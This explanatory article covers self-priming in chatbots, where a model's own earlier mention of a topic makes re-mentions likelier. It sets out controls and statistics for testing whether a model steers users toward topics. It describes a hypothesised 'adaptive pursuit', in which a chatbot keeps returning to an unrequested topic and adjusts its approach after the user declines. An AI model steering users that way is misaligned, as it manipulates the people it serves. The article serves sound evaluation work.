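# Self-priming: how a chatbot's own first mention of a topic can look like steering, and how to control for it

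## What it means when a chatbot keeps returning to a topic

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model, a program that continues text, set up to answer users' messages. People who test these models sometimes want to know whether a model steers its users, meaning that it moves a conversation toward a topic the user did not ask about, such as a product or a political cause. (Engineers also use "steering" to mean adjusting a model's internal activations.) The obvious way to measure steering is to count how often the topic comes up. Self-priming makes this count harder to interpret, because once a model mentions a topic, the mention becomes part of the text from which it writes its next reply, and that can make another mention more likely. A topic that first came up by chance can therefore recur several times.

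In an invented example, a user who is moving house asks a chatbot twenty questions in one evening about boxes, removal firms and the deposit on the old flat. In its sixth reply, about packing the kitchen, the chatbot adds that ten minutes of meditation can help with a stressful week. Its seventh reply, about changing an address, ends with a breathing exercise for meditators. Neither of them mentions meditation again until turn eleven, when the user says it helped and asks what the removal firm's insurance covers. The chatbot explains the insurance and recommends a longer meditation session. It mentions meditation again in its twelfth and eighteenth replies.

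This model mentioned meditation in a quarter of its replies, and a tester could report every mention as steering. But only the mention in the sixth reply came when the conversation contained nothing about meditation. That mention is the *first insertion*, meaning the model's first mention of the topic in a conversation where nobody has raised it yet. The other four are *re-mentions*, which the model wrote with its own earlier remarks in its input. Whether the re-mentions add any evidence beyond the first insertion depends on how a chat works.

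### What the model reads before each reply

A chatbot seems to remember a conversation because the software gives the model the whole conversation so far as one input each time the user sends a message. The model writes its next reply from that input and keeps no running thought between turns (a turn is one user message and the model's reply to it). The *context* is all the text a model reads before it writes its next reply, including its own earlier replies.

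*Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's guide for programmers who use the Claude models, explains that the programmer's software by default sends the full conversation history with each request. The earlier replies need not come from Claude, because the programmer can write them by hand. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, also treats each request as independent. It can store a conversation for the programmer, but it still bills all the earlier text as input on every turn, which suggests that the model has to process it again.

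A model depends completely on the transcript to identify what it said earlier. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, took real conversations, replaced the chatbot's earlier replies with unrelated filler such as Wikipedia passages, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 write the next reply. In one case, GPT-5.2 apologised for its earlier replies, calling them "unrelated garbage text", although it had written none of that text. The filler appeared where the model's replies normally do, and GPT-5.2 had no other record of the conversation.

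There are two exceptions. ChatGPT can draw on saved memories and past chats, as OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains. Some models get back their own hidden reasoning from earlier turns, and Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a case in which that reasoning is sent with the transcript in encrypted form.

### Why a topic persists

The simplest explanation of the five mentions is a *topic prior*, a tendency to raise the topic even when nothing in the conversation has mentioned it yet. Training can produce one by accident. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a model's frequent mentions of goblins to a misjudged reward. A model with a strong prior for meditation would bring it up in both the sixth and the eighteenth replies because of that prior, and the earlier mention would not have caused the later one.

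*Self-priming* is the increase in a model's chance of mentioning something again because its own earlier mention is in the context. Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with a single word in *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*. They tested two speech models that listen and talk at the same time, inserting the word "purple" into a context where it had not occurred and counting how often the models said it over the next twenty seconds. The more often the researchers inserted the word, the more often the models said it. This repetition is no reason to think the models were trained to promote the word. The size of the effect may not transfer to topics in a text chatbot, because a topic is much broader than a word and these speech models fall into verbal loops in long conversations.

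A second case is harder to explain by any aim, because the repeated action does nothing for the task. It involves agents, models that act by issuing commands, or "calls", to other software. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measured how likely small models were to issue an identical call again right after it had failed. An explicit instruction not to repeat a failed call made no clear difference. Replacing the text of the call in the transcript with a description of the failure lowered the log-probability of a repeat by 13.2 nats (units of the natural logarithm), making a repeat roughly half a million times less likely. The wording left in the context kept the repetition going.

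Something similar happens in everyday chats. Huang and colleagues had a second model check 729 replies by GPT-5.2, and it flagged 104 of them (14.3%) for carrying over an error or a habit from an earlier reply. The researchers then retested the 96 replies in the three most common categories, replacing the earlier replies with filler, and all the flagged problems disappeared. Part of that result was guaranteed, since a reply can hardly reuse faulty code that is no longer there. But the retest does rule out the length of the conversation as the cause.

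None of this justifies attributing every re-mention to self-priming. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed 2,973 finished conversations, keeping the user messages but replacing each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". Scores on the final task rose by only 0.027 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they replaced one reply at a time in conversations chosen because the model had done badly, most replacements did not change the outcome. The scores are for tasks such as coding and arithmetic, so they do not measure how topics recur. But the results suggest that a model's earlier replies matter a great deal at some points and hardly at all at others, and that each case needs its own test.

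The explanation that worries testers most is *adaptive pursuit*, in which a model returns to a topic and changes its approach according to how the user responds, as if toward a goal. If the user had answered the sixth reply with "not my thing", a model doing this might have offered meditation two turns later as a way to sleep in a strange bedroom and, after another refusal, as something to do with the children. The definition says "as if" because it is limited to behaviour that a tester can observe, whatever inside the model produces it. The house-moving chat offers no evidence for or against adaptive pursuit, because the user never turned the topic down.

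A topic can also persist through *user echo*, in which the user takes up the model's mention and so puts the topic into the context a second time. This happened in turn eleven, when the user said they had tried meditation and liked it. If the model mentions meditation again in its twelfth reply, it may simply be responding to the user.

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) found that users followed a little over two in five of the directions ChatGPT proposed. In about 825,000 turns from 300 people who donated their ChatGPT histories, the model proposed a direction that the user followed in 18.3% of turns and one that the user did not follow in 24.6%. Karnam and colleagues call these proposals steering, a term they use for any follow-up question or suggestion at the end of a reply. Many of these will have stayed on the user's own subject, so the rate could well be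 lower for an unrelated topic.

Echo becomes a bigger problem when a second model plays the user, which is a common and cheap way to run such tests. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), two models answered each other from a seed sentence, with no further prompts. Many of the conversations became repetitive after some steps, with each model producing text much like what it had just received. A simulated user may therefore repeat the chatbot's topic far more readily than a person with a practical task to finish.

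### Telling the explanations apart

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same chat. In the house-moving chat, a weak topic prior could account for the sixth reply, self-priming for the seventh, and the user's echo for the eleventh and twelfth. All of them might have contributed to the eighteenth. A model in adaptive pursuit would also prime itself, because its earlier attempts stay in the context.

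Observing conversations without intervening makes it hard to tell whether a chatbot repeats a behaviour because of its earlier replies or because similar questions keep prompting it. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) gave models long runs of questions and recorded whether a behaviour was more likely when it had occurred in the previous turn. Refusals persisted most. On one set of questions, the models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time after an answer. But the researchers had placed similar questions next to each other, so even a model that could not see its previous replies would tend to refuse several in a row. The effect weakened when they shuffled the questions. Simhi and colleagues take this to mean that the influence of earlier turns depends on a coherent conversation, but the effect would also weaken if the similarity of the questions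 had caused much of the persistence.

Statisticians know the problem from events that cluster, such as cases of a disease. The cases may cluster because one causes the next ("true contagion") or because some people are more prone to the disease to begin with ("apparent contagion"). Long points out in *Derivation of the negative binomial distribution from the compound Poisson process* that the two can produce exactly the same distribution of counts. For chatbots, self-priming is true contagion. Apparent contagion arises when some conversations invite a topic more than others, as one about a stressful house move invites a mention of meditation. Counting mentions per conversation may therefore fail to distinguish the two, however many conversations the tester collects.

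A fresh conversation is more informative because it begins with no mention of the topic in the context. Suppose the tester sends the same twenty questions in a large number of new chats, leaving out the user's remark about meditation. If a topic prior alone had produced the five mentions in twenty replies, the model's standing rate would have to be near one reply in four. At that rate, treating the replies as independent, only about three new chats in a thousand would never mention meditation (0.75 to the twentieth power). If the standing rate were instead one reply in fifty and self-priming caused the other mentions, about two thirds of the new chats would never mention meditation (0.98 to the twentieth power is 0.67), and in the remainder the mentions would cluster after the first one.

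Varying the user's replies tests for user echo. If echo was sustaining the topic, a user who never picks it up should see fewer re-mentions, while first insertions should be as frequent as before. Under adaptive pursuit, the chatbot should raise the topic again in new chats and adjust its approach to what the user says, for example by trying a new angle after the user declines. Under a plain topic prior, a refusal might make the remarks rarer, but there is no reason to expect them to become better tailored to the user.

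### In what sense the repetition is spurious

Persistence that comes from self-priming is "spurious" only in a narrow sense, because the repetition is real. The user in the example did read about meditation five times, and a user who was irritated by the second mention will be no less irritated after learning that the model was echoing itself. All five mentions count when measuring how much people are exposed to a topic.

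The mistake is to infer from the repetition that training has given the model something like a goal of promoting meditation. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another to the extent that it is more likely under the first. A model with such a goal would probably mention meditation again several times, but so would a model without one that made a single stray remark and is prone to self-priming. The four re-mentions therefore do little to distinguish the two hypotheses, and most of the evidence for a goal comes from the sixth reply, which is a single observation.

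In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, a review of stock phrases and flattery, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that raw frequency is "insufficient on its own" to identify a tic, because technical terms need repeating and some reassurance is appropriate. They also require the phrase to recur either across comparable contexts or within one extended conversation. That is reasonable for tics, which are tiresome whatever their source. But five separate conversations in which the model raises meditation unprompted are much stronger evidence of an aim than five mentions in one conversation.

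The remedy also depends on the cause of the repetition. Retraining is the natural response to a strong topic prior, but trimming old replies from the context might be enough to counter self-priming. If self-priming is strong, a model that seldom raises a topic first can still expose a user to it a great deal.

Two controls help keep self-priming out of a measure of steering. The first is to count only first insertions, recording whether and when the model first raises the topic in each conversation and leaving later mentions out of the score. The second is to reset the context by removing some or all of the earlier conversation before sending the next message, so that the model answers without its own mention in the input. A tester who wants to know what one particular mention caused can also cut it from the transcript, keep the rest of the conversation, and resend the saved user messages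 to see whether the topic comes back.

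## Why one mention makes the next more likely

These controls take time and data, so they are only worth using if one mention in the context makes another more likely. The evidence starts with human writing, because models learn from text in which words already cluster.

### Repetition in human text

Church (2000), in *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation*, measured how words repeat in newswire stories from the Associated Press. He split each story in half and checked whether a word from the first half turned up again in the second. In 1990, 1,143 stories had the word "hostages" in the first half, and 638 of them also had it in the second, a chance of 0.56. Among the 77,344 stories without the word in the first half, only 557 had it in the second, a chance of 0.007. (The gap between these two chances is a version of carry-over, the difference between the chance of a behaviour after it has just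 occurred and the chance after it has not.)

If mentions were independent, a word with chance *p* of appearing in a story would appear twice with a chance of about *p* squared. For the name of Manuel Noriega, the Panamanian ruler, *p* was about 0.006, so two mentions should have occurred in roughly 4 stories in 100,000. In his paper's subtitle, Church described the chance of two Noriegas as closer to *p*/2 than to *p* squared, and he put the actual figure at about 0.75*p*, or 450 stories in 100,000.

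Some words repeat far more than others, as his figures for 1990 show:

| Word | Chance of appearing in the second half | Chance if the first half contains it | Chance if the first half does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noriega | 0.0079 | 0.71 | 0.0026 |
| hostages | 0.015 | 0.56 | 0.0072 |
| Kennedy | 0.012 | 0.27 | 0.0091 |
| John | 0.068 | 0.18 | 0.059 |
| except | 0.016 | 0.049 | 0.016 |

"Kennedy" and "except" are about equally common, but "Kennedy" repeats much more because it identifies a story's topic. Words that identify a topic cluster the most, which makes steering harder to measure. Church also found that a word's overall frequency strongly affects the chance of a first mention but hardly affects the chance of a second. If chatbots behave the same way, a topic that a model almost never raises could still recur readily once it has come up.

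The clustering extends to related words. A word that was missing from the first half of a story but common in similar stories was more likely than usual to appear in the second half, though less likely than a word the story had already used. A mention of meditation might therefore also make "breathing" and "mindfulness" more likely.

Most of this is probably apparent contagion. A news story repeats the word "hostages" because it is about hostages, not because the first use causes the later ones. But a language model has only the text to go on, so after one "hostages" its best prediction is that more will follow. A chatbot makes the same kind of prediction about its own replies. Once it has added a stray remark about meditation, the context resembles the beginning of a text that is partly about meditation, which makes another mention more probable. The first mention in a chat can therefore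 help cause the next, even if such mentions were only correlated in the training text.

In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) found a matching pattern in more than 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia text (a token is a word or a piece of one). The more often a token had already occurred in a passage, the more likely it was to come next. They infer that models repeat themselves because giving repeated tokens a higher probability improves their predictions of the training text. That seems plausible to me, but a stronger test would be to train a model on text without this clustering and check whether it still repeats itself.

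### What a repeated sentence does to a model

In an early study, *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) investigated why models of the time got stuck repeating the same sentence. They pasted a sentence into a model's input up to a hundred times and recorded the probability the model gave to each token of the next copy. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. With further copies, the probability kept rising and then levelled off.

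People rarely write the same sentence twice in a row. In the Wikipedia articles that Xu and colleagues used for training, only about 0.02% of sentences repeated the one before. The models seem to have learned that words tend to recur within a text, and to have extended that pattern to whole sentences. Yan and colleagues also explain the models' repetition this way.

A sentence's probability rose faster if it was higher to begin with. Arithmetic may partly explain this. If an earlier copy multiplies the odds of a word by ten, a word with a 10% chance rises to 53%, while a word with a 0.1% chance rises only to about 1%. The effect matters for self-priming because a model's own replies consist largely of text to which it gave a high probability. Xu and colleagues conclude that a model is especially prone to repeat itself.

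The starting probability may matter less in larger models. Yan and colleagues repeated strings of random tokens to models with up to 65 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the models came to predict even these strings with near certainty. The researchers suggest that the size of the models and their training data explains why this result differs from the earlier one.

Chatbots seldom repeat a sentence word for word, so a second experiment by Yan and colleagues is closer to a real chat. They again repeated a sentence, but kept only two of its tokens and replaced the rest with new random ones each time. After several repeats, the model began to predict the second kept token from the first. The second token's probability rose from almost nothing to about 0.4 when the two were adjacent, and to about 0.2 when other tokens came between them, however many there were. If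 the same thing happens in ordinary prose, a chatbot that has twice recommended meditation for stress may be more likely to do so again when the user next mentions stress, even if the surrounding words have changed.

### Attention heads that copy

Part of the mechanism is known. Today's language models contain many *attention heads*, components that carry information from earlier positions in the text to the position where the model predicts the next token. An *induction head* is an attention head that completes a pattern already in the text. If the context contains "ten minutes of meditation" and the model has just written "ten minutes of", an induction head finds the earlier match and raises the probability of the word that followed it, "meditation". It also does this for meaningless sequences. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) recounts that researchers first identified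 induction heads in two-layer toy models and later found them in Llama-3-8B, a full-sized model from Meta.

An induction head needs a matching phrase to trigger it. Niu and colleagues discovered *contextual entrainment*, in which a token becomes more probable simply because it has appeared in the context. When they put a single random word, such as "Promotion", before an unrelated question about the colour of mangoes, the model became more likely to answer "Promotion". Such words often became 10 to 100 times as probable, but most remained unlikely because they started from probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000.

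Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended the finding to whole sentences and to 26 models. In the six models they examined most closely, putting a sentence in the prompt made each of its tokens about seven and a half times as probable on average. When they switched off a selected 2% to 4% of the attention heads, the factor fell to about three. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads changed almost nothing. This is good evidence that particular components produce much of the effect, and that it is not just a side effect of longer prompts. Training a model to follow instructions, as developers do with chatbots, weakened the prompt's influence on factual answers but did not remove it.

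### Tests on a model's own output

In most of these experiments, the repeated text came from the researchers' prompt. The "purple" test by Kim and colleagues is more direct because they forced the word into the model's own speech, up to 32 times in each of 20 conversations per model. Neither of the two models, PersonaPlex and Moshi, said the word without an insertion. The word's share of PersonaPlex's speech rose sharply over the first four insertions and reached 28.4% at 32. Its share of Moshi's speech stayed below 10% regardless of the number of insertions.

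Since the conversations differed only in the number of insertions, the insertions must have caused the rise. The rise might be smaller in other conversations, because Kim and colleagues chose ones in which the models were going to fall into repetition anyway, at least half a minute later, and models may pick up a repeated word most easily in these. There was also a gap between the two models, so an estimate of self-priming from one model may not apply to another.

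Text models that work through long tasks show a broader kind of imitation. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, measured how agents' attention changed during a task. The share going to the agent's own earlier replies grew steadily, while the share going to the user's messages barely changed. Tokens in a new reply also drew disproportionately on tokens at similar positions in earlier replies, such as the tenth token on those around the tenth position, as would be expected if the agent were using its old replies as templates.

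The imitation seems to hurt performance. Across eight tasks, the model Qwen3-8B scored 54.4 on average with its full history and 64.9 with only the last six rounds. This comparison cannot show that the agent's own replies caused the lower score, because dropping old rounds also removes what the environment sent back. Still, the attention measurements suggest that the replies were the cause.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, studied the same tendency in problems that a user reveals or corrects over several messages. They had GPT-4o trace the causes of wrong final answers, and it attributed 70% to 90% of them to the model's earlier replies. The share is high partly because they only used problems that the model could usually solve when it got all the information at once. More relevant to steering, final answers resembled the previous reply about as closely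 in conversations that ended correctly as in those that ended in error. The models carried over good and bad material alike, so we can infer little from persistence about whether the material serves any purpose.

### From words to topics

A topic is harder to define than a word or an answer, and there is less evidence about topics. In *Dynamics of Spontaneous Topic Changes in Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention*, Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez (2025) study topic changes mathematically in a simplified model with a single layer of attention. They define a topic as a set of rankings that specify, for each token an input might end on, which tokens take priority as the next one. They train the model on two topics, give it an input from one, and examine when it will switch to the other.

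They prove that it can switch only if some lower-priority token occurs in the input more often than every top-priority token. They also prove that if the top-priority tokens are more frequent on average, the chance of a switch shrinks towards zero as the input grows. In the house-moving chat, mentions of boxes and removal firms far outnumber the single remark about meditation, so by this reasoning the chat should stay on the subject of moving. But each further mention of meditation would narrow the gap, so self-priming would matter most once a topic had already come up several times.

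The theory fits steering only loosely. The simplified model can only predict tokens that are already in its input, so it cannot represent a chatbot introducing a topic. It also describes a change in the most probable next token, whereas a chatbot can answer a question about insurance fully and then add one sentence about meditation. The theorems therefore apply better to a topic taking over a conversation than to passing mentions.

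Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez tested the idea on four large models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. Each model continued the opening of a scientific abstract twice, once with extracts from the same paper added and once with extracts from an unrelated paper. The two continuations tended to be more alike when the opening was longer, which suggests that a long stretch of text on one subject protects a model from distraction. However, the distracting text came from a document, not from the model's own replies.

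Liu and Chu tested opinions on social and political questions, which are closer to topics. They put an opinion into the prompt, asked about something else, and measured how much more probable various sentences became. In larger models, the boost to the exact sentence in the prompt was smaller. But the boost to the opposite opinion on the same issue was larger, rising from roughly 0.4 to 0.6 nats per token in the smallest models to 0.8 to 1.0 in the largest, enough to make each token more than twice as probable. Liu and Chu conclude that small models rely more on copying tokens, while larger ones pick up the topic or style of the prompt. If that is right, self-priming in a large chatbot may show up less as repeated wording and more as a return to the same subject in new words. But opposite opinions on one issue share vocabulary, so some of the boost may still come from individual words.

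None of these experiments puts a topic into one of a text chatbot's own replies and counts how often the chatbot returns to it in later turns. The "purple" test used a single word from a model's own output, and the opinion test used subject matter from the prompt. Huang and colleagues edited a chatbot's earlier replies, but they tracked errors and habits, not topics. Self-priming appears consistently for smaller units of text, so it is reasonable to expect it for topics too. A tester has to measure how strong it is for a particular chatbot and topic, for instance by replacing the reply that contains the mention with a neutral one.

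### What holds repetition back

Each mention of a topic makes the next more likely, but the effect levels off, which is one reason most long chats do not end in loops. In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, a 2026 conference presentation, Hu, Luo and colleagues studied prompts that assert the same answer to a question again and again. They proved that the model's internal state settles towards a limit that depends on the question. If the asserted answer still scores lower than its rival at that limit, no amount of repetition will make the model choose it. In tests on six small open models, most layers had nearly stopped changing by the thousandth repetition.

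This result may be less reassuring for topics than for answers. An asserted answer has to replace another answer, which the model may have strong grounds to give, whereas a reply can include a remark about meditation without leaving out any information about insurance.

Xu and colleagues saw the worst loops when a model always wrote the most probable next token. Chatbots usually draw at random from the probable tokens instead, which gives them more chances to leave a loop.

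Developers can also apply a *repetition penalty*, which makes recently used tokens less probable as the model writes. A model gives every candidate token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The standard penalty divides a recent token's score by a fixed number if the score is positive and multiplies it by that number if negative. With a penalty of 1.3, a score of 6 drops to about 4.6, which reduces the token's probability relative to unpenalized tokens to about a quarter of what it was. Kim and colleagues adapted this method for Moshi and found that the number of long conversations that became repetitive fell from 26 of 40 to none.

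A penalty on the tokens in "meditation" makes that word less likely but does not penalize "mindfulness", so the topic can return under another name. A tester who searches only for the original word would then undercount the re-mentions. Someone testing a chatbot through its website usually cannot tell whether a penalty is active.

Training can reduce repetition more selectively. Xu and colleagues trained a model on artificial passages that repeated one sentence to the end, and rewarded it for making each new copy less probable than the last. The model then repeated itself much less and predicted ordinary text as well as before. Wan and colleagues trained agents to prefer the actions they chose with a short history over those they chose with a long one. With the last six rounds as history, this raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 64.9 to 67.4, but Llama-3.1-8B's only from 58.6 to 58.7. Chen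 and colleagues rewarded models for final answers that would have been probable if the user had given all the information in one message.

Developers have good reason not to train repetition away entirely. Molnar, Jumelet and colleagues (2023) point out in *Attribution and Alignment* that people in conversation routinely reuse their own and each other's words, which helps them communicate. A chatbot also needs to return to earlier topics to help with tasks such as planning a house move.

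### Telling a model not to mention a topic

Telling a chatbot to avoid a topic may not work, because the instruction itself names the topic. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) reports that naming a topic in a prompt makes a model more likely to mention it, even when the prompt forbids doing so. The title refers to how people told not to think of a pink elephant find it hard to think of anything else.

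Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, tested this on nine open models. Each prompt introduced a subject, told the model not to mention a certain word, and continued with up to 1,024 tokens of other text. The forbidden word was generally more probable soon after the instruction than long after it, especially when the text that followed the instruction was about the same subject. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no such effect.

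Mann and colleagues used the probability of the word after the longest stretches of text as their baseline, assuming that the instruction's effect had worn off by then. A higher probability just after the instruction therefore shows that a recent prohibition primes the word more than a distant one, but not that the word is more likely than if nobody had mentioned it. The models were also small, and the exception suggests that newer chatbots may handle prohibitions better.

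*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) instead measures how easily a concept can be recovered from the models' internal states. A forbidden concept was much easier to recover than one absent from the text, but harder than one the text simply mentioned. So forbidding a concept appears to suppress it somewhat, but to leave it far more present than not mentioning it at all.

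Telling a chatbot not to mention a topic puts that topic in the context, so a prohibition is a poor substitute for leaving the topic out. It also prevents the tester from observing whether the chatbot would have raised the topic first. Tests in which the user turns the topic down have the same problem. A user who says "please stop suggesting meditation" repeats the word, so if the chatbot suggests meditation again, priming could explain it, as could adaptive pursuit. In a conversation about a move, the user could instead say "I'd rather stick to the move," which declines the suggestion without naming it.

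## How repeated mentions inflate a measure of steering

Suppose a chatbot has a weak topic prior for meditation and a strong tendency to repeat itself. Until it first mentions meditation, it has a 2% chance of doing so in each turn, which statisticians would call the *hazard* of a first insertion. After that, it has a 30% chance of a re-mention in each later turn. Each conversation lasts 20 turns, and the users never bring up meditation themselves. With these invented figures, we can calculate how much of a count of mentions comes from self-priming.

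### A worked example

As in the earlier calculation, a 2% chance per turn of a first mention means that about 33% of 20-turn conversations contain the topic. This share depends only on the hazard, so it would be the same if the chatbot never repeated itself.

The average number of mentions also depends on how early the first one comes. On average, 16.6 of the 20 turns begin with no mention in the context, and 3.4 begin with at least one. Each of the 16.6 turns has a 2% chance of a first insertion, which gives 0.33 first insertions per conversation. Each of the 3.4 turns has a 30% chance of a re-mention, which adds 1.01 re-mentions, for a total of 1.35 mentions. Without self-priming, all 20 turns would have a 2% chance of a mention, and the average would be 0.40.

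In general, for a hazard *h*, a re-mention chance *r* and a conversation of *n* turns:

*A* = (1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ) / *h*

*M* = *hA* + *r*(*n* − *A*)

Here *A* is the average number of turns that begin with no mention in the context, and *M* is the average number of mentions. If a first mention makes no difference, *r* equals *h* and the formula reduces to *hn*, which gives the 0.40.

Self-priming raises the average number of mentions in conversations that contain the topic from 1.20 to about 4.05. About one conversation in eight would have five or more mentions, so the house-moving chat would not be unusual. But a tester who knew the 2% rate and assumed that mentions were independent would expect five or more in only one conversation in 26,000, and might well take such a chat as proof that the model was pursuing the topic.

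The inflation grows with the length of the conversation, because a longer conversation has more turns after the first insertion:

| Turns | Conversations with any mention | Mean mentions without self-priming | Mean mentions with self-priming | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.20 | 0.44 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 33% | 0.40 | 1.35 | 3.4 |
| 40 | 55% | 0.80 | 4.24 | 5.3 |

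Two testers studying the same chatbot could therefore report very different rates of steering per turn just because one ran longer conversations.

Self-priming can also make a count of mentions rank models in the wrong order. A rival chatbot might have a 4% chance of mentioning meditation in every turn, twice the original's hazard, but no tendency to repeat itself. It would bring up the topic in 56% of conversations and average 0.80 mentions. The original averages 1.35, so it would appear to steer more, although it is much less likely to raise the subject at all. Comparisons between versions of one model have the same weakness. If an update cut the re-mention chance from 30% to 10% and left the hazard unchanged, the average would drop from 1.35 to 0.67, and a tester might conclude that the developer had halved the model's tendency to steer toward meditation.

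The result depends heavily on how long self-priming lasts. The example assumes that one mention raises the chance for the rest of the conversation. If the 30% applied only in the turn right after a mention, and the chance then fell back to 2%, the average would be 0.54, only about a third above the 0.40. To correct a count, a tester therefore has to know both how strong the effect is at first and how quickly it fades.

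### How much 1,000 turns are worth

Counting turns also makes a result look more precise than it is. Suppose a tester runs 50 conversations of 20 turns each and treats the turns as 1,000 separate observations. If mentions cluster within conversations, many of those turns repeat information from other turns in the same conversation.

The *intraclass correlation* measures this clustering as the share of total variance that lies between conversations. It is zero if turns from the same conversation are no more alike than turns from different ones. The *design effect*, which Kish introduced for surveys that sample people in groups, is the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an estimate. For groups of equal size, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives it as approximately 1 + *ρ*(*B* − 1), where *ρ* is the intraclass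 correlation and *B* is the number of observations per group.

With 20 turns per conversation and an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 0.2 × 19, or 4.8. The 1,000 turns then carry about as much information as 208 independent ones (1,000 / 4.8), and the margin of error is about 2.2 times (√4.8) as wide as it would be for 1,000 independent turns. In the worked example, the chatbot mentions meditation in 6.7% of turns. The 95% margin of error is about 1.6 percentage points either way if the turns are treated as independent, and about 3.4 after applying the design effect.

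A correlation of 0.2 is realistic. Self-priming alone gives the worked example an intraclass correlation of about 0.17. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individuals in their answers, found a correlation of 0.258 among answers to the same prompt. With 20 answers per prompt, the design effect was 5.90, so 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent ones.

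For a fixed number of turns, more conversations are usually better than longer ones. At an intraclass correlation of 0.2, 50 conversations give no more information than 250 independent turns, however long they last. Spreading 1,000 turns over 200 conversations of five turns each would give as much information as about 556 independent turns, if the correlation stayed the same. But the tester can't see from short conversations what a chatbot does late in a long one.

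The standard remedies treat each conversation as the unit of analysis. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for how far scores in the same group move together. If the scores within each group are identical, each group counts as one observation. Another option is to resample whole conversations with replacement many times and measure how much the result varies between samples. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026), an analysis of 202 conversations, found that ignoring the dependence between turns substantially increased false positives, and that the strength of the dependence differed greatly between measures. So a tester should not apply a correction worked out for one measure, such as reply length, to mentions of a topic.

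The design effect is an approximation. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) instead recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the underlying rate vary from group to group. The choice of model matters most when mentions are rare, because the usual margins of error are then unreliable.

Clustering can even help when a tester compares two chatbots. *Who Gets Named* gave every model the same prompts and compared the models within each prompt, which removed the differences between prompts and made the comparison more precise. A tester can do the same by sending identical user messages to both chatbots. The turns within each conversation still depend on one another, so the tester should compare whole conversations.

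These corrections widen the margin of error around the average of 1.35, but they don't bring the average closer to 0.40 because the count still includes the re-mentions.

### Clustering without self-priming

The design effect is the same whatever causes the clustering, so a tester can use it to calculate margins of error without knowing the cause, but can't use it to identify the cause. A tester who has learned about self-priming may make the opposite mistake and attribute all clustering to it.

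Suppose half of a chatbot's conversations are about tax, and in these it has a 1% chance of mentioning meditation in each turn. The other half are about stress, and in these the chance is 30%. The chatbot has no self-priming, so a mention doesn't affect later turns in either half. A tester who pools the turns will still find that the chatbot mentions meditation 29% of the time after a turn with a mention and 13% of the time after a turn without one, a carry-over of 16 percentage points.

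The carry-over appears because each reply is evidence of which kind of conversation it came from. If a reply mentions meditation, there is a 97% chance that the conversation is about stress, compared with 41% if it doesn't. In conversations about stress, the chance of another mention is 30%.

This is apparent contagion, which statisticians met early in the study of accidents at work. In 1920, Greenwood and Yule assumed that each worker's risk was constant but that some workers had higher risks than others. In Pólya's model, each event makes the next more likely, because a ball drawn from an urn is put back with extra balls of the same colour. Feller's *On a General Class of "Contagious" Distributions* (1943) treated both models within one class of distributions. According to *Distributions to model overdispersed count data* (Coly, Yao and colleagues, 2016), Feller stressed that these opposite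 assumptions had led to the same distribution.

In *On the Theory of Stochastic Processes, with Particular Reference to Applications*, Feller used the number of goals in football games as an example and suggested that a combination of the two explanations was usually closest to the truth. A combination is probably closest to the truth for chatbots too.

A tester knows the order of events, which the early accident statistics did not record. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, credits Bates and Neyman with showing in 1951 that separating the two explanations requires individual histories. Heckman, an economist, wanted to know why women who had worked in the past were more likely to be working now. Work might have raised their wages or changed their preferences, which he called true state dependence. Or some women might have been more likely to work all along, which would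 make the dependence spurious. He found that past work did matter for women beyond their childbearing years, but that methods that handled the differences between women badly "dramatically overstate" its effect.

Heckman explains that pooling causes the overstatement because giving everyone the same baseline leaves each person's own tendency in the error term. People with a strong tendency to work are also more likely to have worked before, so the regression attributes part of the tendency's effect to their past work. Giving each person a separate baseline avoids this. For a chatbot, that means comparing turns after a mention with other turns in the same conversation. In conversations of only 20 turns, this overcorrects slightly. A mention raises the average of its own conversation, which makes the remaining turns look low by comparison. A chatbot with no carry-over would therefore appear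 roughly five percentage points less likely to mention the topic right after a mention than at other turns.

A flat rate of mentions across turns is evidence against strong and lasting self-priming. In the worked example, the average chance of a mention rises from 2% in the first turn to about 11% in the twentieth, because the topic has come up in more of the conversations by then. In the mixture of tax and stress conversations, the chance is 15.5% in every turn.

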